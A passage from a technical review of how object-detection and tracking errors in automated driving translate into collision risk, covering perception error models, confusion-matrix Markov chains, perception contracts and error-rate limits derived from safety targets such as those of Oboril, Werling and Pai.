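A tracker removes many of the short gaps in detection before they reach the planner. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) describes the usual loop. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where every known object should be, matches the predictions to the new detections, and updates the matched tracks. Many trackers do this with a Kalman filter, which averages the prediction and the measurement, weighting each by its likely accuracy. If a track has no match, the tracker can keep moving it along its predicted path for a while before dropping it.

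Tracking makes most of the flickering detector's misses harmless, but it can't recover the pedestrian whom the selective detector never finds, because a track has to start with a detection.

The predicted path can also be wrong. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and starts to brake at 6 m/s² just as the detector loses it. After 0.9 seconds, a tracker that assumes constant speed will place the car 2.4 metres too far ahead and overestimate its speed by 5.4 m/s. The planner receives an unbroken track with nothing in it to trigger braking.

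Dropping a track too early can delay braking. In motorway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking, and more than a quarter of the runs ended in a collision. In those collisions, the vehicle had reappeared before the crash, but the controller treated it as a new object. How long a gap a car can tolerate depends on the situation. In one example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

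Trackers can prolong false detections as well as correct ones. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes a method that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images, to keep tracking vehicles through frames where the detector misses them. The method can also turn a sporadic false detection into a continuous one. A planner that would have ignored a false detection in a single frame may then brake.

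A tracker's performance also depends on how its own car moves. On the *A2RL Vmax* (2026) racing data, a standard tracker did well on straight sections but broke up tracks and confused other cars' identities when its own car turned sharply. The paper suggests that the Kalman filter could not follow the other cars' sudden apparent motion.

Some tracking measures record the timing that recall leaves out. *nuScenes* measures how long a tracker takes to pick up an object and the longest gap in each track, on the grounds that many short breaks may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) goes further and measures survival by the age of the gap:

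survival at age a = gaps that the track survives up to age a / all gaps that last at least a

A track counts as surviving only if it keeps its identity and stays close enough to the true position at every point the tester checks. A separate score records whether the tracker gives an object its old identity back when the detector finds it again. Identity matters because the tracker calculates speed from successive positions that it assigns to the same object.

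### Injecting errors into a simulation

Even a full description of the gaps does not show whether the car will crash. One way to find out is to let the real planner drive in a simulator and corrupt the object list that it receives. A perception error model (PEM) generates these errors. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, define it by

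PEM(true objects) ≈ perceived objects = true objects + error

The model covers the size and timing of the errors, the zones around the car in which they apply, and outside conditions such as light or fog. The simulator does not need to produce camera images or lidar scans, which saves a lot of computation.

Piazzoni and colleagues connected Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, to the LGSVL simulator and bypassed Apollo's perception. In their first scenario, the car catches up with another vehicle, follows it and stops behind it at a red light. A two-state Markov chain determined when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the object list. The researchers varied the share of time the vehicle was visible from 0 to 100%. They also varied the average time before it appeared or disappeared, up to 10 seconds. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

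The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the undetected intervals had a much larger effect. The car could avoid a collision even when the system detected the other vehicle only a small part of the time, if these intervals were short enough.

The 75% figure should not become a recall target. It comes from one planner and one kind of encounter, in which the other vehicle is always directly ahead, and the errors were designed by hand rather than fitted to a detector. Even a detector that finds 90% of pedestrians can miss the rest selectively.

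Short gaps in tracking were harmful in another test, which Piazzoni and colleagues modelled on a fatal crash in 2018. A pedestrian walked across the road, and the system detected the pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability it lost the track and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As this probability approached one half, each track lasted only about two frames. The planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, and the car did not brake. To follow a vehicle, the planner had needed only a detection of something ahead, but here it needed an unbroken track.

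They also added random position errors with standard deviations of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. These made little difference to safety, but the test was weak. When the pedestrian stood still in the road, the car failed even with perfect perception, so errors could hardly make the result worse. Random errors also place a pedestrian too near about as often as too far away. By contrast, in Liao and colleagues' parking simulation, where misplaced boxes mattered a great deal, a detector could place its boxes consistently too far away.

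Later work based such models on measured errors. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) fits the models to data from Apollo and nuScenes and uses them to compare camera, lidar and combined set-ups in simulation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses models of missed detections and measurement noise to analyse a controller mathematically.

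### When a good fit gives the wrong driving

An error model is useful only if the car drives the same way with it as with the real detector. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) checked this for several surrogates, which are models that imitate a detector's output using less computation. In the first test, run in the CARLA simulator, the car followed a faster vehicle that suddenly changed lane and revealed a parked car. The real detector was PIXOR, a lidar-based model, combined with a Kalman filter.

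The researchers compared three surrogates. A "Gaussian fuzzer" shifts the true positions and speeds at random but never leaves out an object. A logistic regression selects which objects to leave out and reports the rest at their exact positions. A small neural network both leaves out objects and shifts the positions and speeds of the rest, using each object's distance, motion, size and occlusion.

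| | Objects found | Squared position error | Peak braking (1 = maximum) | Time of peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR detector | 48% | 0.273 | 1.00 | 13.5 s |
| Neural network | 53% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 13.5 s |
| Logistic regression | 24% | 0 | 0.52 | 15.8 s |
| Gaussian fuzzer | 100% | 0.295 | 0.38 | 19.0 s |
| Perfect perception | 100% | 0 | 0.09 | 19.9 s |

The fuzzer's position error is within 10% of the real detector's, but the car braked gently with the fuzzer and made an emergency stop with the detector. The car's path with the fuzzer differed from its path with the detector by an average of 4.9 metres, as much as its path with perfect perception did. A developer who had validated the fuzzer by position error alone would have concluded that the car handles this situation comfortably.

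Modelling the number of misses is not enough either. The logistic regression missed more objects than PIXOR did, yet the car braked only half as hard, probably because the regression missed the parked car at less critical moments.

Sadeghi and colleagues then tested the neural surrogate on much longer and more varied CARLA routes, this time imitating a detector called CenterPoint. The car hit other vehicles 60 times with CenterPoint, 63 times with the surrogate and 23 times with perfect perception. Although the totals for CenterPoint and the surrogate were similar, the median time between collisions was 41 seconds with CenterPoint and 63 seconds with the surrogate. The car also completed 82% of its routes on average with CenterPoint and 94% with the surrogate.

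Part of the difference comes from false alarms, which the surrogate cannot produce. CenterPoint sometimes misclassified street furniture as a road user, which disrupted the planner. The surrogate also treats each frame separately, so its misses persist only while its inputs, such as occlusion, account for them. If a detector always missed people in dark clothing, this surrogate would detect them in some frames and miss them in others. But the neural surrogate cut the time for a simulation step to about a twentieth in the first test.

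### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Simulation gives an estimate from a limited number of runs. If the car and road are simple enough, a developer can calculate the probability of a safe outcome instead. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a confusion matrix C. Its entry C(y, x) is the probability that perception reports y when the truth is x. This is one of their matrices:

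| Perception reports | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The car's state s is its position and speed. At each step the controller acts on the latest report, so the probability of moving from one state to another is

Pr(s₁ → s₂) = sum of C(y, x) over all reports y that make the controller take the car from s₁ to s₂

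The probability of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the drives that meet the safety requirements.

In the example, a road consists of 65 cells, and a pedestrian may be standing beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if the pedestrian is present, and must not stop in that cell otherwise. The car can change its speed by one cell per step. It slows down when it detects an object, speeds up when it detects nothing, and follows a stopping plan when it detects a pedestrian.

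A car that starts at a speed of ten cells per step needs 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is the whole distance available. It therefore has to slow down at every step. For the first nine steps, a report of either a pedestrian or an object will do, and the last report has to be a pedestrian:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

The paper gives 0.895, a misplaced decimal point for 0.0895. So a system that recognises the pedestrian in two frames out of three stops correctly on only one approach in eleven. A car limited to one cell per step can stop in a single step, so only the last report matters and its probability of stopping correctly is 10/15, or 67%. In general, this probability falls as the initial speed rises, because a fast car has fewer chances to recover from a wrong report.

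Multiplying probabilities across steps assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same matrix. If perception gave the same report throughout the approach, the fast car would stop correctly on 67% of approaches instead of 9%. Assuming independence lowers the estimate here because one wrong report is enough to spoil the stop, whereas it greatly raised the estimate in the traffic-light example, where one correct detection was enough. An engineer therefore cannot treat the assumption as cautious without examining the controller, although some calculations give bounds that hold for any dependence between frames.

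Badithela and colleagues also found that maximising recall is not always the best strategy. Raising recall usually lowers precision, and a car that sees pedestrians who are not there breaks the requirement not to stop. Their formulas allow a simple comparison for the slow car:

| | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives on if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 95%, precision 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Recall 80%, precision 95% | 80% | 98% |

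If a pedestrian is present on one approach in ten, the detector with lower recall meets the requirements 96% of the time, and the one with higher recall meets them 81% of the time. But the lower-recall detector fails to stop for four times as many pedestrians. The calculation gives an unnecessary stop the same weight as driving past a waiting pedestrian, which few safety engineers would accept. The result is best read as a warning that recall alone does not determine whether the car meets all its requirements.

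### Real detectors in the chain

A follow-up, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), applied the method to YOLOv3 on 85 nuScenes scenes. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians. The probability of meeting the requirements was around 20% at a maximum speed of one cell per step, and lower at higher maximum speeds. The researchers note that the detector used a single camera, had been trained on other data and had no tracker, so the figure is weak evidence of how a modern vehicle would perform.

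The choice of matrix mattered more. Using a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds. The probability also rose when the matrix recorded only whether perception had detected any pedestrians, because the car has to stop for a group even if it detects only one person in the group. In a test with randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 only when the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

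The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each one with a range. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins, calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each, and widen the interval to allow for changes within the bin. To be 95% confident about 20 bins together, they would need 99.75% confidence in each. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also uses intervals instead of single probabilities.

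Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method on an emergency brake in CARLA. They collected 181,000 detector outputs, then let the car approach a parked car 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. It crashed 330 times. The simple method, which doesn't use intervals, still gives a range for the probability of a safe stop because the model of the car's motion is approximate, but that range never contained the true probability. The interval method's range contained it for every bin width, though the range became very wide when the bins were large.

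This is good evidence that single estimates can mislead even with a large data set. But the model still makes the chance of detection depend only on the current distance, so it cannot represent a particular car that the detector keeps missing. The test could not expose this weakness because the obstacle was always the same red Toyota Prius.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract defines a set of allowed perception outputs for each true situation, without using probabilities. An engineer then proves that the controller keeps the car safe whenever perception stays within that set. The contract is a mathematical form of the agreement between perception and planning teams that Hoss and colleagues described.

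Suppose a car brakes fully whenever perception reports an obstacle 30 metres away or less, and at its current speed it can stop safely from 25 metres. The contract can then allow perception to overestimate the distance by up to 5 metres. By the time the obstacle is 25 metres away, the reported distance is at most 30 metres, so the car is already braking. Failing to detect the obstacle at that distance would break the contract.

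Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states from which the car can always remain safe. A car one metre behind another at motorway speed has not yet crashed, but it would not be in R. If h is perception, g the controller, f the motion of the car and M(x) the set of outputs allowed in state x, then

conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in scope, h(x, e) is in M(x)

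correctness: for every state x in R and every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R

If the car starts in R, conformance means that the first output is allowed, and correctness means that the next state is also in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car stays in R whether errors are independent or last for minutes, as long as they stay within the contract.

Engineers can prove correctness from the equations of the car and controller. Conformance is harder to prove because nobody can test a neural network in every state and environment, so researchers check it on data. Earlier work used contracts to verify a lane-keeping system and automated drone landings.

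Miao and colleagues used the idea to correct perception while the car is driving. Their software estimates the set of true states that could have produced each perception output, then controls the car as if the riskiest one were the actual state. To estimate this set, they trained a neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs.

Tests of the correction in the CARLA simulator covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With two learned models, YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lanes, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%, and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

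Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to violations of conformance, the requirement that the estimated set contain the true state. In separate test data, this held for 91.2% of individual observations. The proof requires 100%, so it did not apply to the system as built. The 91.2% figure also does not show whether the violations were scattered or came one after another in heavy fog.

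The results also depended strongly on the controller. Each steering method was tested in 15 bad-weather scenarios, and the correction made all 15 safe with one method, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. A test of how well the estimated sets cover the true states on average across a data set would not have predicted this difference.

### What each method needs and what it can conclude

| | Perception error model | Markov chain from a confusion matrix | Perception contract |
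|---|---|---|---|
| Data on perception | Labelled sequences that show how long errors last | Error rates, preferably by distance | Evidence that outputs always stay within the allowed set |
| Model of the rest of the car | The planner itself and a simulator | A finite list of states and a rule for moving between them | Equations for the car and controller, and a set of safe states |
| Successive errors | As persistent as the model makes them | Independent in the basic method | Any pattern within the allowed set |
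| Conclusion | How often the car crashes in the simulated scenarios | The probability of meeting a formal requirement | The car stays safe while perception keeps to the contract |

An error model suits a planner that is too complicated to describe in equations. However, it takes very many runs to observe rare crashes, and leaving out one kind of error can completely change the result, as happened with the Gaussian fuzzer, which did not model missed objects. The Markov chain gives an exact answer, but only for a simplified car, and that answer is of little use if real errors persist over time. The chain is probably most useful for comparing requirements and finding out which errors matter to a given controller.

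The contract supports the strongest conclusion and divides the work most clearly. After retraining a detector, the perception team has to recheck conformance, but the proof of correctness still holds. With the other two methods, the developer has to repeat the whole calculation or simulation. A new controller, however, requires a new proof.

If a detector sometimes misses a pedestrian completely, no useful contract will always hold. To calculate a collision rate, a developer has to know how often perception violates the contract, how long each violation lasts and what the car does during it.

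## Setting perception error limits from a vehicle-level target

A perception contract defines which errors are acceptable, but a developer also needs to know how often perception may break it. One way to set that limit is to divide the vehicle's acceptable collision rate by the rate at which the vehicle meets situations where a perception error would matter. The result is a criterion for the perception module that a test team can check.

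### A car that brakes for stationary objects

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, apply this method to a very simple car. It drives at a constant speed v along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear. Perception estimates the distance to the nearest object f times a second, and the car brakes fully as soon as an estimate falls below a threshold c. Stopping takes a distance b, which is shorter than c. At least one estimate therefore has to trigger the brakes while the car crosses the buffer between c and b. The number of estimates it is certain to get there is

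k = (c − b) × f / v, rounded down

At 20 m/s, with ten estimates a second and a buffer of 10 metres, k is 5. The collision rate is then a product of two numbers, one for the road and one for the car:

collisions per km = objects per km × probability that no estimate in the buffer triggers the brakes

The second number depends on how errors in successive frames are related, which the developer rarely knows. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore calculate limits for it. Let p₁ to p_k be the probabilities that each single estimate is too high to trigger the brakes. All the estimates cannot fail together more often than the most reliable one fails alone, so

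probability of failing to brake ≤ smallest of p₁, ..., p_k

The two sides are equal in the worst case, when a failure of the most reliable estimate always coincides with failures of all the others. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, which gives a lower bound:

probability of failing to brake ≥ p₀ × p₁ × ... × p_k

The extra term p₀ allows for one more estimate than the guaranteed number. If each estimate fails 10% of the time and k is 5, the car fails to brake on somewhere between one in a million and one in ten approaches.

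The upper bound holds for any pattern of errors, but the lower bound holds only if errors in successive frames tend to occur together, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect. If a failure in one frame made success in the next more likely, the true probability could fall below the lower bound.

In the worked example, the target is fewer than one collision in 100,000 km. Road statistics show fewer than 0.01 objects per km, and tests show that the last estimate in the buffer fails with a probability below 0.001. The collision rate is then below 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per km, which meets the target. Only one of the k estimates has to satisfy the limit. If each of the two measured limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, both are right with a probability of at least 90%.

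### Sample sizes and their conditions

Vaicenavicius and colleagues also calculate how much data a team would need to show that a car meets a stricter target of less than one collision per million km. The team could show that the road has fewer than 0.001 objects per km and that the chosen estimate fails less than once in 1,000 times. For 90% confidence overall, this takes 15,922 test frames and about 26,500 km of road on which someone has counted the objects. A team that relied on driving alone would need 2.3 million km without a collision.

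These sample sizes assume that both true rates are half their limits, and even then the team has only about an 80% chance of showing that each rate is below its limit. A detector closer to its limit needs far more data. If it failed 0.9 times in 1,000 instead of 0.5, the team would need roughly half a million frames.

The calculation also treats the 15,922 frames as independent trials, so a few long videos would not be enough. If each frame has to come from a different object, collecting them in traffic is unrealistic. On a road with 0.0005 objects per km, a car would meet about 13 objects in 26,500 km and would need to drive 32 million km to meet 15,922. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest collecting the perception data in designed laboratory experiments. The reduction in road testing then depends on the staged objects resembling those on the road, and the 90% confidence level does not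 account for error in that assumption.

The example also leaves out false alarms. In it, the car can stop when nothing is there and restart safely, but on a real road the car behind might hit it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not claim the example is realistic, and they propose extending it with similar limits on how often false alarms occur and how much harm they do.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

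The upper bound gives a sufficient condition for safety, meaning that if the detector meets it, the car meets its target. Engineers find such conditions by assuming the worst about everything they do not know. To find a necessary condition, which the car must meet to be safe, they assume the best instead. If the car still misses its target, they have shown that it is unsafe.

In the first worked example, the car is allowed to fail to brake on at most one approach in 1,000. With k = 5, it is sufficient for one of the five estimates to fail less than 0.1% of the time. The necessary condition is that the product of all six probabilities is at most 0.001. If the six are equal, each can be at most 0.001^(1/6), or about 32%. A detector that fails more often than that at every distance in the buffer is too unreliable, assuming the road has 0.01 objects per km.

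Between 0.1% and 32%, neither condition shows whether the car is safe. A team could find out by recording complete approaches and counting those in which no estimate triggers the brakes. This count includes the effect of any dependence between frames, but it applies only to the combination of speed, frame rate and braking threshold tested.

The single-frame limit is easier to reuse because replacing the detector does not change the number of objects on the road. On a road with a tenth as many objects, the same detector could fail ten times as often and still meet the target.

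### Errors per hour on the motorway

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, apply a similar division to ordinary traffic. They work at Intel and at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. Their model is

λ = sum over error types and speed ranges of (share of time at that speed × λ_p × p_S)

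MTBF = 1 / λ

where λ is the vehicle's failure rate, λ_p the rate of perception errors and p_S the probability of being in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. One type of error makes the scene look more dangerous than it is, as a false alarm does. The other makes it look less dangerous, for example when perception misses a vehicle or places it too far away.

The model counts only errors that change the planner's judgement of whether the car is safe. For a car following another, an error of the second type counts if

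perceived distance > safe distance > true distance

The safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Suppose it is 60 metres and the vehicle ahead is 50 metres away. An estimate of 65 metres counts as a dangerous error because the planner would treat the gap as safe. An estimate of 55 metres is also wrong, but it does not count because the planner would still treat the gap as too short. If perception misses the vehicle, the perceived distance is infinite, so the miss counts too.

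To find p_S, Oboril and colleagues used HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was slowing down or was so close that the car behind could reach it within five seconds.

| | 80–100 km/h | 100–130 km/h | 130–180 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 23.4% | 64.0% | 12.6% |
| Vehicle ahead slowing | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
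| Close and accelerating | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Close and at constant speed | 27.9% | 15.2% | 8.8% |
| All dangerous situations | 30.8% | 17.6% | 11.5% |

Weighted by driving time, the car is in a dangerous situation 0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 19.9% of the time. (The paper also prints 0.176 for this figure, which is the value for the middle speed range alone.) For a mean of one million hours between collisions, the limit on errors is therefore

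λ_p = 0.000001 / 0.199 = 0.000005 per hour

or one error in 200,000 hours. The paper's introduction gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 without a unit, but at that hourly rate the mean time between collisions would be only about 500,000 hours.

The unit matters because a reader could easily mistake "1 in 100,000" for the share of objects that perception may miss. A system that processes ten frames a second handles 36,000 an hour, so one bad frame in 200,000 hours is one in about 7 billion, a rate far too low to test by measuring recall on a benchmark.

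Oboril and colleagues calculate that German motorways had 19,980 accidents with serious or fatal injuries in 2019 over 252.8 billion km. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one accident every 130,000 hours or so. The target of a million hours is about eight times as long. They left false alarms out of the motorway calculation because a false alarm would have noticeable consequences in this traffic only if it caused hard braking for more than a second.

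### From measured errors back to collisions

The model can also estimate a collision rate from measured perception errors. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of Lyft recordings and found three misses that could have led to serious injury, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as an error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints the unit as "errors/second"). Multiplying this rate by the motorway probabilities gives a serious collision about every 25 minutes. They present the figure as an illustration, since PointPillars is a research model and the Lyft data do not come from motorways.

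The result depends heavily on what counts as one error. If each of the three misses counts once, the time between collisions rises from 25 minutes to 2.3 hours. The recordings have five frames a second. At ten, the same misses would span 34 frames and the calculated collision rate would double, although the car would be no more dangerous. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how long errors last.

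*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes these durations in a model of a car that switches between eight states, one for each combination of location (open road or intersection), speed (fast or slow) and braking (on or off). When a hazard requires braking, perception detects it in time, detects it late or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can end in an accident or resolve itself, for example because the vehicle ahead speeds up again. On the open road, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average above 15 m/s, and 1.6 seconds at lower speeds, before the car notices it or crashes. The same perception system can therefore have different accident rates on different parts of a route.

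### Rain, hidden vehicles and other common causes

Multiplying an error rate by the probability of a dangerous situation is correct only if errors are no more frequent in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Oboril and colleagues assume this. Bad weather is an obvious reason to doubt it, as a constructed example shows:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 90% | 10% |
| Perception errors per million hours | 1 | 10 |
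| Time in dangerous situations | 18% | 36% |

On average, the car makes 1.9 errors per million hours and spends 19.8% of its time in dangerous situations. Multiplying the averages gives 0.38 collisions per million hours. Calculating dry and wet driving separately gives 0.9 × 1 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.36 = 0.52, which is about 40% more.

Hidden objects can create a stronger link between perception misses and dangerous situations. Suppose the vehicle ahead hides a stopped car and then changes lane. Perception could not detect the stopped car before that moment, and little time is left to brake. The misses are therefore concentrated in the seconds when they matter most. Child pedestrians are another example. In simulated tests of an automatic brake, *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found failures involving children, who look small to a camera. Children may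 also be more likely than adults to run into the road.

In the motorway calculation, assuming that errors occur independently of dangerous situations can understate the collision rate by a factor of at most five. If each error causes at most one collision, the collision rate cannot exceed the error rate, so a developer who assumes nothing about dependence would allow one error per million hours instead of five. The factor is only five because dangerous situations, as Oboril and colleagues define them, make up a fifth of the driving time. For a situation that takes up one ten-thousandth of the time, assuming independence could understate the collision rate by a factor of up to 10,000.

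The rule for counting errors also makes the error rate depend on how often close encounters occur. An error of the second type counts only when the true distance is already shorter than the safe distance, so all such errors that a team counts in real traffic come from close encounters. Multiplying their rate by 19.9% would then account for the rarity of these encounters twice. The Lyft calculation is less affected because Oboril and colleagues assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that their own car was driving at the speed limit. Under these assumptions, many more misses count, regardless of how the traffic was actually moving.

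Measurements also suggest that error rates change with conditions. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested groups of four PointPillars networks on KITTI and nuScenes. On nuScenes, 33% of the reported cars were wrong in clear daylight and 42% in rain. On KITTI, the share rose from 34% for nearby detections to 76% for those more than about 35 metres away. These figures count wrong reports rather than missed cars, and the rain scenes also differed in location and traffic. Still, the increase with distance is a reason to question another of Oboril and colleagues' assumptions, that the rate of misses does not depend on speed. They argue that this holds as long as the sensors reach beyond the safe distance. But a car braking at 8 m/s² from 130 km/h needs about 80 metres to stop, so at high speed it depends on detections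 at long range.

Patel and Jung also tested whether a detector that meets an error limit in one condition still meets it in another. They rejected detections on which the four networks were too uncertain, choosing the cut-off in clear weather so that at most 10% of the accepted detections in an average frame were wrong. In one test, this share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections, was slightly better in rain (0.856 against 0.844), so checking it would not have revealed the increase in errors.

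Counting frames overstates the evidence because frames from one recording share the same road and weather. Each half of the nuScenes comparison had only 9 to 12 rain recordings. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames, they could no longer show that the cut-off failed in rain, but they could not show that it worked either.

Salay and colleagues handle common causes by splitting each dangerous situation according to the conditions that affect perception:

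probability of an error in the situation = sum over conditions of (probability of an error in the situation under that condition × share of the situation with that condition)

For a car approaching a stopped vehicle, the share of rain must be calculated from such approaches, not from driving in general. Salay and colleagues say that developers can reuse a general figure for rain where rain is equally common in all situations, and they expect this to be true often but not always. Splitting by condition removes the error in the constructed example, but the team has to think of each condition and needs separate test data for it.

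### Dividing the limit between sensors

Common causes matter just as much when a developer combines several sensors to reach a strict limit. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They calculate risk as

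injuries per hour = situations per hour × probability of wrong behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

In an example with invented numbers, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, and failing to react always causes a collision, which is fatal one time in ten. If the developer allows one fatal collision per billion hours from this situation, the car may fail to react with a probability of at most

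0.000000001 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.0000005

or once in two million encounters. Testing this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, which is impractical even on a test track.

BMW's solution is to use three separate channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, and to brake when at least two of them detect the obstacle. If they fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that at least two fail is

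p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Werling and colleagues suppose that three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 obstacles, respectively, in 1,000 encounters. They estimate each channel's failure probability as (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2), which avoids treating a channel with no failures as perfect. The combined failure probability is then about 0.000011, still 22 times the limit. Showing a probability that low by testing only the combined system would take around 100,000 encounters. To meet the limit, three equally good channels would each have to fail less than once in about 2,450 encounters, which a team could test.

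The small sample is enough only if the channels fail independently. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background. If a common cause made two channels fail together in one encounter out of 10,000, the car's failure rate would be 200 times the limit, but a test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such failure.

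The same problem can impair perception and braking at the same time. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Werling and colleagues note that ignoring such links can make the estimated risk too low or too high. They represent known common causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. They also train the three channels on separate data. The system in their illustrative design does not operate in rain.

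### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a recall requirement from an aviation safety objective, using the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Aviation rules allow a failure with minor consequences up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance between the parts of the system and arrives at a limit of one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

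The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124, this equals the limit of 1 in 5,000. Pai adds a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 90% on single images. The calculated failure probability is then about 1 in 20,000.

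The required recall depends on the confirmation rule. With the same formula, the detector could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8% if the system needed seven. A lower threshold also lets more false alarms through. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and says the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

To test the recall figure, Pai calculates a sample size n from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

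n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2 × ε²)

With a tolerance ε of 0.012 and a probability δ of 0.001 that the measurement is off by more than ε, n is 26,393 independent images.

Successive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If the detector always found a sign in all 12 images or in none, a recall of 90% would mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. In the worst case, the misses would always come in groups of exactly seven, and the system would fail on 12 × 0.1 / 7 = 17% of approaches. Guaranteeing the safety objective for any pattern of misses would require a recall of about 99.99%.

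Pai argues that engineers can use the independence assumption to set requirements as long as they do not also use it to check them. The tests must use realistic sequences of images and include the original limit of one missed sign in 5,000 operations. This avoids the mistake if engineers test that limit, but a detector that has passed only the recall requirement may still miss far too many signs.

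The aviation limit is also comparatively lenient because the pilots are the main safeguard and the system only warns them if they overlook a sign. In BMW's example, nobody has to watch the road, and the limit for failing to react is 400 times lower.

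## A linking argument worked through for a stopped car ahead

BMW's limit for failing to react and Pai's limit for missed signs each concern a single hazard. A safety case for a whole car has to cover every hazard that a perception error can cause and combine the results into one figure. The most complete published attempt is probably the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template that Salay and colleagues tried out on the lidar detector PointPillars. Its argument starts from a limit on crashes caused by misperception and divides that limit until each remaining claim concerns something a team can count, measure or calculate.

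### Hazardous misperception patterns

A single missed frame rarely causes a crash, so the template works with sequences of errors. A hazardous misperception pattern has two parts:

- a scenario in which some particular behaviour of the car would end in a crash, given how the other road users react
- all the sequences of misperceptions that would cause this behaviour in that scenario

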